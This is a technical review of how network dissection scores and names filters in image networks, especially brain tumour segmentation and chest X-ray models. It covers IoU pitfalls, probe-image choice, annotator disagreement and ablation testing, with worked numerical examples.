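Suppose a filter marks 500 pixels on a slice, and 300 of them fall on a tumour of 400 pixels. The two masks together cover 600 pixels, so the IoU is 300/600 = 0.50. If the 200 pixels outside the tumour lie in separate patches, a clean-up step that keeps only the largest region deletes them. The IoU rises to 300/400 = 0.75, although the filter itself has not changed.

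If we add a slice with no tumour, on which the filter marks 300 pixels, the pooled score drops from 0.75 to 300/(400 + 300), or 0.43. The clean-up doesn't prevent this, because the false patch is the largest region on its slice and is kept.

Tumour-free slices are common in BraTS even though all 285 training scans from 2018 contain a tumour, because few tumours reach from the top of the brain to the bottom. Scoring only the slices with tumours therefore leaves out much of the evidence about false alarms.

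Averaging the scores of single slices doesn't solve the problem, because IoU isn't meaningful for a tumour-free slice. It is 0 if the filter marks even one pixel and 0/0 if it marks none. BioExp avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator of the Dice formula, but it doubles the constant in the numerator. When a slice has no tumour and the filter correctly marks nothing, the code therefore returns a Dice of 2, although the maximum is 1. Averaging over many such slices would inflate a filter's score. Pooling the pixels from all slices before dividing avoids this.

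Clean-up can also lower the score, especially for small structures. BioExp's thickening step adds about one pixel on two sides of a mask. A perfect mask of 20 × 20 pixels grows to 21 × 21, and its IoU falls from 1 to 0.91. A perfect 5 × 5 mask grows to 6 × 6, and its IoU falls to 0.69.

### Coarse activation maps

The deeper layers of a segmentation network have too little resolution to outline a small lesion. After four halvings, a slice of 240 × 240 pixels becomes a map of 15 × 15 values, each covering a cell of 16 × 16 = 256 pixels. Suppose a lesion measures 10 × 10 pixels and the program enlarges the mask by copying each value across its cell, as BioExp does. If the lesion lies inside one cell, the best possible IoU is 100/256 = 0.39. If it is centred on the corner where four cells meet, the best possible IoU is about a quarter of that, 100/1,024 = 0.10, which requires marking all four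 cells.

Bau and colleagues enlarge the map by interpolation before they apply the threshold, which gives smoother outlines but makes the size of the mask depend on the height of the peak. If a single value in the map is high and all its neighbours are zero, the mask covers about 5 pixels when the threshold is 90% of the peak, about 157 at 50%, and about 686 at 10%. So when a filter responds more strongly to one of two lesions of the same size, that lesion gets a larger mask.

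Researchers can estimate the effect of resolution by shrinking the expert's mask to the layer's grid, enlarging it again and scoring it against the original. This score is roughly the best that a filter in that layer could achieve. Reporting it beside each filter's score makes comparisons between early and deep layers much fairer.

### Boxes instead of outlines

Many medical datasets mark disease with rectangles because they are faster to draw than outlines. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, used both to dissect DenseNet121 networks that read chest X-rays. The networks had learned from labels for whole images, such as the diseases present, a COVID-19 severity score, or "healthy" or "unhealthy". One probe dataset had boxes around eight kinds of disease, and another had outlines of disease, parts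 of the lungs and medical devices, for 14 concepts in all. The researchers kept the 0.5% threshold and the 0.04 cut-off.

The main comparison was between two versions of the disease classifier. The second was trained with more weight on errors in images that showed a disease, because such images were rare. The number of detectors rose from 65 to 100, and the number for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) tripled, but the network's disease classification scores did not improve.

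The weighting made an even larger difference to the network that learned only "healthy" or "unhealthy". Without it, most of the detectors related to an enlarged heart or a widened central chest, but many detectors for pneumonia, consolidation and collapsed lung tissue appeared once it was applied.

A bounding box usually contains healthy tissue as well as disease. In an invented example, a 2,500-pixel lesion sits in a 5,000-pixel box. One filter has 500 active pixels, all on the lesion, and another has 500 in a healthy corner of the box.

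| Location of the filter's 500 active pixels | IoU with the outline | IoU with the box |
|---|---|---|
| On the lesion | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| In a healthy corner of the box | 0 | 0.10 |

The box halves the good filter's score and gives the bad filter the same reduced score, so both count as detectors. Boxes also make concepts hard to compare. If a network has more detectors for a disease marked with outlines than for one marked with boxes, the shape of the marks could be the reason.

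Khakzar and colleagues also summed pixels only over the images that contain the concept, whereas Bau and colleagues include every image with a label of the same kind. Suppose a filter marks the same 500 pixels of the lower right lung on every X-ray, healthy or not. On X-rays with pneumonia there, those pixels lie inside a labelled box of 5,000 pixels, so the filter scores 0.10 and counts as a pneumonia detector. If one X-ray in 20 shows pneumonia and all 20 are included, the score drops to 500/(10,000 + 5,000 − 500) = 0.034, and the filter no longer counts as one. Leaving out the other images can be reasonable, because an X-ray without a pneumonia box may still show pneumonia, but the resulting score doesn't measure false alarms on healthy people.

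Khakzar and colleagues stress that the comparison between networks matters more than the counts themselves, which is a fair defence. They followed two of the severity networks through training and found more detectors than at the start. Detectors for consolidation and for hazy patches called ground-glass opacity increased, while those for the left lung decreased. The images, boxes and cut-off stayed the same, so most of these distortions should affect both counts. Reporting the scores would make the comparison stronger, because 35 extra detectors could be filters that improved greatly or filters that crossed the cut-off by rising only from 0.039 to 0.041.

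### Why IoU is still a reasonable measure

Most alternatives to IoU have worse problems. Accuracy, the share of pixels where the filter and concept masks agree, is almost useless for small structures. Necrosis covers 0.05% of the volume in low-grade patients, so a filter that marks nothing is 99.95% accurate.

The two label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues show this weakness. If a filter matches a 100-pixel concept perfectly, removing half of the labels reduces the overlap to 50 pixels out of 100, and IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Adding 100 false labels instead makes the overlap 100 pixels out of 200, and IoU also falls to 0.5. For the necrosis filter, removing half the labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.975%.

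A measure passed if it dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of filters in every version of both tests, with both real filters and simulated perfect ones. Five measures passed: IoU, Dice (also called F1), correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which combines the results from all possible thresholds. Accuracy failed because it fell for only 24% of the real filters when labels were missing. Dice and IoU always rank filters in the same order.

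The choice of test images can make a good measure unreliable. Correlation passed the tests easily when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled the inputs evenly. But when they drew half of the inputs from those that activated the filter most, the correlation score dropped for only 60% of filters in the test with false labels. Scoring a tumour filter only on slices where it responds strongly could hide overly general labels in the same way.

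Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. The perfect tissue filter, with *p* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.005, has an IoU of 0.0333, which is below the 0.04 cut-off, yet IoU passes both tests. Removing half of the tissue labels lowers the score to 0.0323, just enough to pass, and doubling the labels lowers it to 0.0167. The tests check that a score gets worse when a concept's labels get worse, but not that a score of 0.3 means the same for necrosis as for white matter, or that the score is comparable after clean-up.

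### What to report with a score

The most useful additions are the two proportions that IoU combines. La Rosa and colleagues call them activation coverage (the share of the filter's active pixels that lie inside the concept) and detection accuracy (the share of the concept that the filter covers). If *A* and *D* are these two shares, then

IoU = 1 / (1/*A* + 1/*D* − 1).

A filter can therefore have a low IoU because it marks mostly the wrong things or because it marks only a small part of the right thing. La Rosa and colleagues found both problems in ordinary network dissection labels. For 50 AlexNet filters, IoU averaged 0.03, activation coverage 15% and detection accuracy 13%. This means that, on average, 85% of a filter's active pixels lay outside the concept it was named after, compared with 93% in DenseNet161.

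An invented pair of filters shows how these numbers can change the interpretation. Both are active on 1% of pixels.

| | "Edema" filter | "White matter" filter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's share of all pixels | 0.59% | 7% |
| IoU | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Highest possible IoU | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Active pixels inside the concept | 45% | 90% |
| Concept pixels the filter covers | 76% | 13% |

The edema filter's IoU is three times the white matter filter's, but more than half of the pixels it marks are not edema. The white matter filter's IoU is close to the highest it could reach, and 90% of the pixels it marks are in white matter. That 90% should be compared with 47%, the share expected if activations were scattered at random in the brain.

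For a tumour network, researchers should also report the score before and after clean-up, and the average number of active pixels on tumour-free slices. Scores at several thresholds would show whether the label depends on the threshold they chose. Correlation between the raw activations and the concept mask needs no threshold, so it is a good second measure.

Researchers should also report how many filters they searched, and give the best filter's score on images that weren't used to choose it, as *Net2Vec* (2018) does with photographs. With brain scans, those images have to come from different patients, because neighbouring slices of the same brain are nearly identical.

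## Why a filter with a good score can carry the wrong name

Even with a sensible threshold and accurate masks, a filter can score well and still get the wrong name, because the score compares it only with the listed concepts and only on the probe images. The right concept may be missing from the list, or different tissues may look alike on the scans. A filter that finds nearly all of a small tumour can still respond mostly to healthy tissue. A name that fits one scanner or group of patients may not fit another.

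### The right concept is not on the list

The list of labelled concepts for tumour networks is very short. Gadolinium brightens tumours, but it also brightens blood vessels and the choroid plexus, the tissue inside the ventricles that makes cerebrospinal fluid. Correia de Verdier and colleagues report that automatic segmentation often mistakes vessels and choroid plexus for enhancing tumour. Another common error is to mark lesions that were already bright on T1 before the injection, such as old bleeding. BraTS has no labels for any of these, so a filter that responds to them as well as to tumour will probably be named "enhancing tumour".

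| What the filter responds to | Enhancing tumour | Vessels and choroid plexus | Old bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour only | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Anything that takes up contrast | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Anything bright on T1Gd | Active | Active | Active |

Suppose a scan has 20 cm³ of enhancing tumour and 5 cm³ of vessels and choroid plexus, and a filter highlights all 25 cm³ and nothing else. Its IoU for enhancing tumour is 20/25 = 0.8, which looks like excellent evidence that it detects tumour. Its IoU for "tissue that takes up contrast" would be 1.0, but nobody has labelled that concept. To tell the three filters in the table apart, a radiologist would need to label vessels, choroid plexus and old bleeding on a modest number of scans.

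Repeating the dissection on resampled images doesn't solve this problem. Yan and colleagues collect a filter's most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of 100 resampled runs, and they prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. But they assume that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin, so in the example above, all 100 runs could still return "enhancing tumour".

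Yan and colleagues also imagine a chest X-ray network with a filter labelled "lung opacity" that responds instead to markings used by one hospital. Masks would probably expose this error, because a marking in the corner of an X-ray shares no pixels with the lungs. A method that labels whole images could miss it if lung opacities were more common at that hospital than at others.

### Different tissues that look the same

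A filter that responds to anything bright on FLAIR will overlap the BraTS edema label, but what the bright area contains depends on the patient. According to *A unified FLAIR hyperintensity segmentation model for various CNS tumor types* (2025), in grade 2 and 3 gliomas that enhance little or not at all, the bright area is the tumour itself, usually without edema. In glioblastoma, the most aggressive glioma, the bright area beyond the enhancing tumour can be a mixture of edema and infiltrating tumour cells. Around metastases it is edema. The name "edema detector" would therefore be reasonable for patients with metastases but wrong for many with lower-grade gliomas.

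Some bright areas are unrelated to tumours. *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* (2023), which covers gliomas in sub-Saharan Africa, excludes old strokes and small-vessel disease from the label. Correia de Verdier and colleagues also exclude the bright caps often seen at the edges of the ventricles.

A filter's average score can hide these false alarms because the tumour-related region is large. *Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities* (Baig, Vidic and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 62 cm³ for the FLAIR-bright label across 647 scans. If a filter marks all 62 cm³ and another 5 cm³ of unrelated bright tissue, its IoU is 62/67, or 0.93. With 20 cm³ of unrelated tissue, the IoU is still 0.76.

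If the probe images come from younger patients, they may contain too little unrelated bright tissue to show that a filter labelled "edema" is only detecting brightness. A better test uses scans from people who have old strokes or small-vessel disease but no tumour. A real edema filter should stay mostly inactive on these scans, while a brightness filter will mark the bright patches. It would also help to score the raw FLAIR scan alongside the filter, because similar scores would suggest that the filter may only be detecting brightness.

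### False alarms when the target is small

Suppose tumour covers 1% of 100,000 pixels. A filter that responds to 90% of the tumour and only 5% of everything else sounds like a good detector.

| | Pixels | Marked by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 1,000 | 900 |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

The filter is active on 5,850 pixels, of which 900 are in the tumour and 4,950, or 85%, are outside it. Its IoU with the tumour is still 900/5,950 = 0.15, nearly four times the 0.04 cut-off. For half of its active pixels to be in the tumour, the filter would have to cover the same 900 tumour pixels while responding to no more than about 0.9% of the pixels outside the tumour.

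This filter is active on 5.85% of pixels, more than the thresholds used by Bau and colleagues or Natekar and colleagues would keep. A 1% threshold counts only its strongest activations, which may well lie mostly inside the tumour. But the next layer also receives the weaker activations, so a name that fits the strongest ones can still describe the filter's full output poorly.

### Butterflies and buses

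Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a similar pattern in networks that classify photographs. They ran AlexNet on 721,536 images that it classified correctly and compared several measures of how selective a unit is. Their main example is a unit in a fully connected layer, which isn't a filter in the usual sense because it produces one number per image instead of a map.

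| Measure | How it works | Result for the unit and "monarch butterfly" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity | (*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*), where *A* is the average activation for the class and *B* the average for all other images | 0.92 |
| Localist selectivity | Whether every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does | No |
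| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the threshold where the difference is largest | 0.82 |
| False alarms at that threshold | Share of images above it that belong to other classes | Over 99% |

The first and last rows can both be true because butterflies are rare. The dataset has 1,241 monarch butterflies, and 59 of them are among the unit's top 60 images. A threshold that accepts only those 60 images gives one false alarm but misses 95% of the butterflies. Of the butterflies it misses, 72 don't activate the unit at all.

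Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies, but it also lets in more of the other images, which outnumber butterflies 580 to 1. For example, a threshold with a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 12% has a high informedness, 0.82, but lets in about 86,000 other images along with 1,170 butterflies. Informedness doesn't depend on how rare a class is, so for a rare class the threshold that scores best can produce many false alarms.

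A unit can also look selective by one measure and not by another. Across the units that Gale and colleagues analysed, the correlation between precision and maximum informedness was only 0.15. They found no unit for which more than 8% of a class's images produced higher activation than every image from other classes.

Gale and colleagues then looked at filters that Zhou and colleagues had labelled "bus" by network dissection. They used 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed a school bus, trolleybus or minibus. The table lists the filter with the highest IoU for "bus" in each network.

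| Network | Trained on | IoU for "bus" | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other images | Buses in the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |

Fewer than a third of random sets of 100 images would contain a bus, so 45 buses in the VGG-16 filter's top 100 is strong evidence that the filter has something to do with buses. But most of its top images show something else. The last filter responds three times as strongly to buses as to other images on average, yet none of its top 100 images shows a bus. Another filter in the same network had a lower IoU of 0.08, but 58 of its top 100 images showed buses.

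Parts of this criticism have a good answer. Gale and colleagues judged whole images by a single label, whereas network dissection compares pixels. If a bus filter marks a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light", that is a false alarm in their test but a success in network dissection. They also used published IoU scores instead of running the dissection themselves, and they tested the filters on different photographs, so the change of images could account for some of the disagreement.

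These objections weaken Gale and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion also depends on how good a detector has to be, which they themselves call a question of terminology. But someone who names the butterfly unit from its top 60 images still doesn't know how it responds to the other 1,182 butterfly images.

The same arithmetic applies to the aeroplane filter that Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested on whole photographs, where it had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. If the filter were right 85.6% of the time both on photographs with aeroplanes and on those without, and one photograph in 1,000 showed an aeroplane, more than 99% of the photographs it picked out would not show one.

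The objection about whole images is easy to avoid for a tumour network, because every voxel in BraTS is labelled. For every threshold, researchers could plot the share of the tumour where a filter is active and the share of the filter's active pixels that fall outside the tumour. None of the studies of filters in tumour networks discussed so far reports such a plot.

### The same filters with other probe images

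In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of the Broden dataset. In the layer before the output, 123 filters passed the 0.04 cut-off with both datasets. The two datasets gave very different labels to 60 of these filters according to the main text, or 69 according to the full list in the appendix.

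| Filter | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | 0.08 | Potted plant | 0.19 |
| 435 | Runway | 0.07 | Airplane | 0.19 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.07 | Horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.04 | Bus | 0.28 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.19 | TV | 0.09 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count "runway" and "airplane" as similar labels, although they name different things that appear together. By that standard, "edema" and "tumour core" would also be similar, so for medical purposes the disagreement may be worse than their count suggests.

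Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom images often show a person or an animal lying on the bed, while ADE20K's tend to show the whole room.

The researchers also considered whether these filters respond to several unrelated things, but concluded that this was not the explanation because only 7 of the 69 filters passed the cut-off for both of their labels. This check can miss such filters, because a filter can respond to a rare concept and still fall below the cut-off. If horses are very rare in ADE20K, for example, a filter that is active on 0.5% of all pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 for "horse" there, even if it marks every horse.

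They advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training images, and they offer a way to check this. They kept the network fixed except for its last layer, which they retrained on the probe images to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained network matched only 63.7% of those answers on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20K, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with test images from its own dataset. Using held-out BraTS scans to probe a network trained on BraTS follows this advice, but the resulting labels may not apply at a hospital whose scans look different.

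Labels can change even when the images come from the same collection. Yan and colleagues measured how often a filter received its most common label across their resampled datasets. For network dissection, the average was 79.2% in ResNet-50 and 91.3% in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but only 27.8% in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. About seven labels per ConvNeXt filter accounted for 90% of the runs. CLIP-Dissect's average in ConvNeXt was 53.7%, so network dissection isn't always the more consistent method.

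Resampling changes only which photographs the program uses from one collection, so labels will probably vary more between collections or hospitals. With brain scans, researchers should resample whole patients instead of single slices.

### Noise in the probe images

In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) kept the same images but added random noise to them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, is too faint to see in a photograph, but they report that it changed the labels of up to 28% of the filters in deeper layers.

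However, the 28% figure is for MILAN, which writes a short description of each filter's strongest activations. Network dissection was much more robust. The table gives the results for the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, with noise in every probe image.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Labels changed, network dissection | Labels changed, MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
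| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

Network dissection labels changed less in earlier layers. In the third block of layers, noise of 0.02 changed no labels, and noise of 0.05 changed fewer than 1%. The type of noise also matters. When Srivastava and colleagues used Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, 12.5% of the network dissection labels in the last layer changed at 0.02 and 41.6% at 0.05.

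The noise test for network dissection counted any new label as a change, so some of the changes may be harmless, such as one word for a vehicle replacing another. The results don't include the gap between each filter's top two scores. A label that changes under faint noise may have won by only a tiny margin, and printing the runner-up beside it would show this without a noise test.

Srivastava and colleagues also showed that deliberately altering a small share of the probe images, too subtly for people to notice, can change most of the labels in the deeper layers.

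They tested only networks that classify photographs, though they cite the study by Natekar and colleagues as an example of a safety-critical use. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a brain tumour network since. It would need only the network, the existing masks and noisy copies of the scans. Because the tumour regions are nested, the labels most likely to change are probably those of filters that score almost equally for two regions, such as edema and whole tumour.

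### Other scanners and other patients

Brightness on MRI has no fixed unit, and contrast between tissues depends on the scanner and its settings. Suppose edema has a value of 120 and white matter 70 on one scanner, while a second scanner gives values 1.5 times as high, 180 and 105. If a filter copies the scan's brightness values, a single threshold of 100 marks only edema on the first scanner but both tissues on the second. Most networks receive scans rescaled to prevent this, but simple rescaling can't correct a change in the relative brightness of two tissues.

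Such differences can greatly affect how well networks perform. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that performance dropped on images from a different scanner in 11 of 14 comparisons, and that it dropped most for MRI on average. In *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*, Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the fairly simple task of separating the brain from the rest of the head. Surface Dice, which compares outlines instead of areas, fell from 0.85–0.89 to as low as 0.09 on scans from an unfamiliar source.

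Shirokikh and colleagues then retrained parts of the networks on scans from the new source. Retraining the first layers worked better than retraining the last ones in almost every comparison, which suggests that early filters depend most on the scanner. If so, an early filter's name, such as "white matter", may be especially likely to be wrong at another hospital. Srivastava and colleagues found that labels were less stable in deeper layers, but they added noise rather than changing the contrast. Neither study of scanner differences dissected any filters, so we don't yet know how much the labels themselves would change.

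The clearest medical example of a network's output depending on its training patients comes from Baig and colleagues. They trained one network only on patients who had already been treated, many of whom had a cavity left by surgery. It then marked a surgical cavity in 59% of scans taken before treatment. A necrotic core and a surgical cavity can look much alike, and training only on treated patients does less to teach a network to distinguish them.

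Suppose this network has a filter that responds to both resection cavities and necrotic cores. The filter might get the label "resection cavity", with a good IoU, if it is scored on treated patients. It would get the label "necrotic core" if it is scored on untreated patients, who have no cavities. A network trained on both groups marked false cavities in only 7% of the untreated cases, so cavities and necrotic cores are evidently distinguishable on most scans. A researcher who wants to know whether a filter distinguishes them needs both kinds of patient in the probe dataset.

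### When annotators disagree

All of these scores are calculated as if the experts' masks were correct, but experts segment the same case differently. Baig and colleagues had a second neuroradiologist independently segment 111 cases. The table gives each mean Dice between the two sets of masks and the corresponding IoU.

| Region | Mean Dice | Median Dice | IoU for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
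| FLAIR-bright region | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Enhancing tissue | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Resection cavity | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Necrotic core | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

For most regions the mean is well below the median, so the experts agreed closely on many cases and very poorly on some. For the necrotic core, a quarter of the cases had a Dice of 0.53 or less.

This much disagreement can affect a filter's name. In these 111 cases, the FLAIR-bright region makes up about 62% of the whole lesion by volume. A filter that marks exactly the whole lesion would therefore have an IoU of about 0.62 with the FLAIR-bright region, close to the 0.65 between the two experts. An IoU of 0.62 for "edema" could come from a good edema filter scored against a different expert's masks, or from a whole-lesion filter. Measuring how much of the tumour core the filter covers would distinguish the two.

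Annotators agree more when the task is simpler. In *ReMIND*, a public collection of scans from brain surgery patients, two research fellows each outlined the same ten tumours as single regions. Their average Dice was 0.92 for the five enhancing tumours and 0.86 for the five non-enhancing ones. The BraTS organisers are also measuring how much annotators disagree with themselves and with each other. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (2025) describes four rounds of annotation of the same dataset by two pairs of annotators.

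Researchers can test a filter's name by using masks of the same scans drawn by different experts. If the filter scores 0.55 for edema and 0.50 for the whole tumour with one expert's masks, and the order reverses with another's, the evidence doesn't support choosing either name.

Missing labels are easier to deal with. They lower even a perfect edema filter's IoU, but the filter still covers all the edema that the experts marked. Oikarinen and colleagues show that the share of marked edema that any filter covers stays the same when labels go missing at random. In practice, though, experts are more likely to miss faint or small areas, so a filter that also misses those areas will look better than it is.

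Finally, agreement between experts can come partly from software. For the 2024 BraTS data, Correia de Verdier and colleagues combined the outputs of five segmentation networks and gave the result to annotators to correct. Two people who correct the same automatic mask will probably agree more than two who segment the scan from scratch. A filter in a similar network may also match the final mask partly because it reproduces errors that the annotators left uncorrected. Scoring filters on a few dozen scans that experts have segmented from scratch would show how much this affects the scores.

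## Testing whether a labelled filter affects the segmentation

A filter's IoU is computed from its activation map, so it doesn't depend on what later layers do with the filter's activations. The next layer multiplies those activations by weights. If all of those weights were zero, the filter would have no effect on the output, but its IoU would stay the same. So a filter can outline edema perfectly even if the network's edema mask doesn't depend on it.

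A filter with a low score can also strongly affect the segmentation. For example, a filter might respond to the bright caps at the edges of the ventricles, and the next layer might subtract its activations so that the network doesn't mark the caps as edema. The filter's IoU with edema would be close to zero, yet removing it would add false edema around the ventricles.

### Freiesleben's objection

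Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. Network dissection tests only the first, which is that the part must be active when the input shows the concept. The second is that removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction.

Freiesleben finds the results weak even there. The best example Bau and colleagues show has an IoU of about 0.3, and they don't explain the 0.04 cut-off. Only a small fraction of the filters in their ResNet pass that cut-off for any concept. About three quarters of the concepts match no filter, while "airplane" matches 37.

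Some of these numbers are less damaging than they look, because the 0.5% threshold keeps the scores for many concepts low however good the filter is. But the objection about function doesn't depend on the threshold, and it applies directly to the tumour networks. The 2019 preprint by Natekar and colleagues, *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks*, presents dissection as a way "to determine the function of individual filters", but the study includes no ablation.

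### How to run an ablation

For a filter labelled "edema", the test could go as follows.

1. Write down the expected result first. If the label describes the filter's role, removing the filter should lower the Dice for edema much more than the Dice for tumour core.
2. Run the unchanged network on patients whose scans played no part in labelling the filter, and record each patient's Dice for each region.
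3. Run the network again with the filter's activation map set to zero, or to the filter's average value, at every location. Leave all the weights as they are and don't retrain, because retraining lets other filters take over.
4. For each patient and region, subtract the first Dice from the second. A negative result means that the ablation did damage.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for perhaps 20 randomly chosen filters from the same layer with similar average activity.

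*Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that outline bowel polyps and skin lesions, defines the change in Dice this way. It tests the differences paired by image and estimates their uncertainty from 10,000 resamples. For brain scans, the resampling should draw whole patients rather than individual images.

The comparison with other filters matters because removing almost any filter does some damage. A filter with large activations contributes more to the next layer's totals, so removing it changes them more, whatever its label. If the labelled filter is no different from 20 matched filters, it has a 1 in 21 chance of doing the most damage. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies a similar rule in physics, where a feature counts as causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the effects of matched controls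 and is specific to the concept.

Specificity is hard to judge in tumour networks because many of them label as edema any part of the whole tumour that they don't assign to another region. Suppose a network segments a slice with 600 pixels of edema and 400 of tumour core perfectly, and ablating a core filter makes it miss the entire core. Those 400 pixels are then labelled as edema, and the Dice for edema falls from 1 to 2 × 600/(600 + 1,000) = 0.75, although the filter had nothing to do with edema. The error can be traced to the core because the Dice for tumour core drops to 0 while the Dice for whole tumour stays at 1.

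### Zero or the average

Zero is a natural replacement value for a filter that is inactive on healthy tissue, because the filter often has that value anyway. It can be a bad choice for a filter that is always active. Suppose a filter's activation *a* is 4 in healthy tissue and 6 in edema, and a filter in the next layer computes 5 − *a*, with negative results set to zero. The second filter normally gives 1 in healthy tissue and 0 in edema. If we set *a* to zero, it gives 5 everywhere, five times its usual maximum. Later layers then receive values they never received in training, and the segmentation may fail for that reason alone.

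Setting *a* to its average avoids this. Most brain tissue is healthy, so the average is close to 4 and the second filter gives about 1 everywhere. This removes only the difference between edema and healthy tissue, as the test should. But the average has to come from inside the brain. If the filter is zero in the background, which fills about 85% of a BraTS scan, its average over the whole scan is only about 0.6.

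Setting filters to their average activations can do more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found a significant difference when they removed growing numbers of filters from image classifiers. One possible reason is that most filters are inactive on most images, so it is unusual for many to be moderately active at once. Reporting both versions would be sensible for a tumour network. A third option is to replace the filter's activation map with its map from another patient, which keeps the values realistic but puts them in the wrong places.

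Some researchers try to remove a filter by setting its weights to zero instead of its activation map. If batch normalisation follows, it subtracts a stored average from the filter's output and adds a constant, so the result is usually not zero. Setting the activation map to zero after normalisation avoids this problem.

### Skip connections and duplicate filters

An ablation can also miss a filter's real role, because the same information may reach the output by another route, such as a U-Net's skip connections. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how much information skip connections can carry in an example with small, tightly packed shapes, where a network without them reached a mean IoU of 0.870 and a U-Net reached 0.943.

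If a researcher zeroes only the copy of an early activation map that continues down the encoder, the decoder still receives the other copy through a skip connection. Ablating a filter at the bottom of the U may also have little effect, because the skip connections bypass it. *Cut Inner Layers* (2022) found that the innermost layers of a U-Net that generates images contain many unimportant filters. A lack of effect would be easier to interpret in the SimUnet, which has no skip connections.

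Duplicate filters cause a similar problem. Suppose two filters both have an activation of 10 in edema and 0 elsewhere, and the network marks a pixel as edema when 0.5*a*₁ + 0.5*a*₂ − 4 is above zero. In edema the total is 6. Removing either filter alone lowers it to 1, so the mask doesn't change and the filter looks useless. Removing both lowers it to −4, and the edema disappears from the mask.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this kind of redundancy in image classifiers. The remedy is to ablate all the filters with the same label together and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size.

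### A filter that passes on IoU and fails on ablation

The numbers below are invented. The filter is labelled "edema" with an IoU of 0.39, nearly ten times the 0.04 cut-off, and four other filters in the layer have the same label.

| Filters set to zero | Change in Dice, edema | Change in Dice, tumour core |
|---|---|---|
| The "edema" filter | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| One matched filter (average of 20) | −0.006 | −0.005 |
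| All five "edema" filters | −0.015 | −0.012 |
| Five matched filters (average of 20 groups) | −0.021 | −0.018 |

Removing the "edema" filter does slightly less damage than removing a typical filter, and the damage isn't specific to edema. The third row makes it unlikely that the other four "edema" filters were compensating for its removal, though unlabelled filters or a skip connection could still be doing so. The label still fairly describes what the filter responds to, but the network segments edema almost equally well without the filter. An engineer investigating why the network misses edema in some patients would have little reason to start with this filter.

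### Ablation in image classifiers

Most of the evidence on real networks comes from classifiers of photographs, and it at first appears contradictory. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each filter was for one class, using the same (*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*) formula that Gale and colleagues applied to the butterfly unit. They then removed filters one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error. If selective filters were more important, removing them would increase the error more. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

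Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective filters may be misleading. But they didn't test selectivity for features such as wheels or snow, and said their results might not apply to that kind of selectivity.

In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a single filter barely affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class. When they removed a filter that responds to beds from a scene classifier, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

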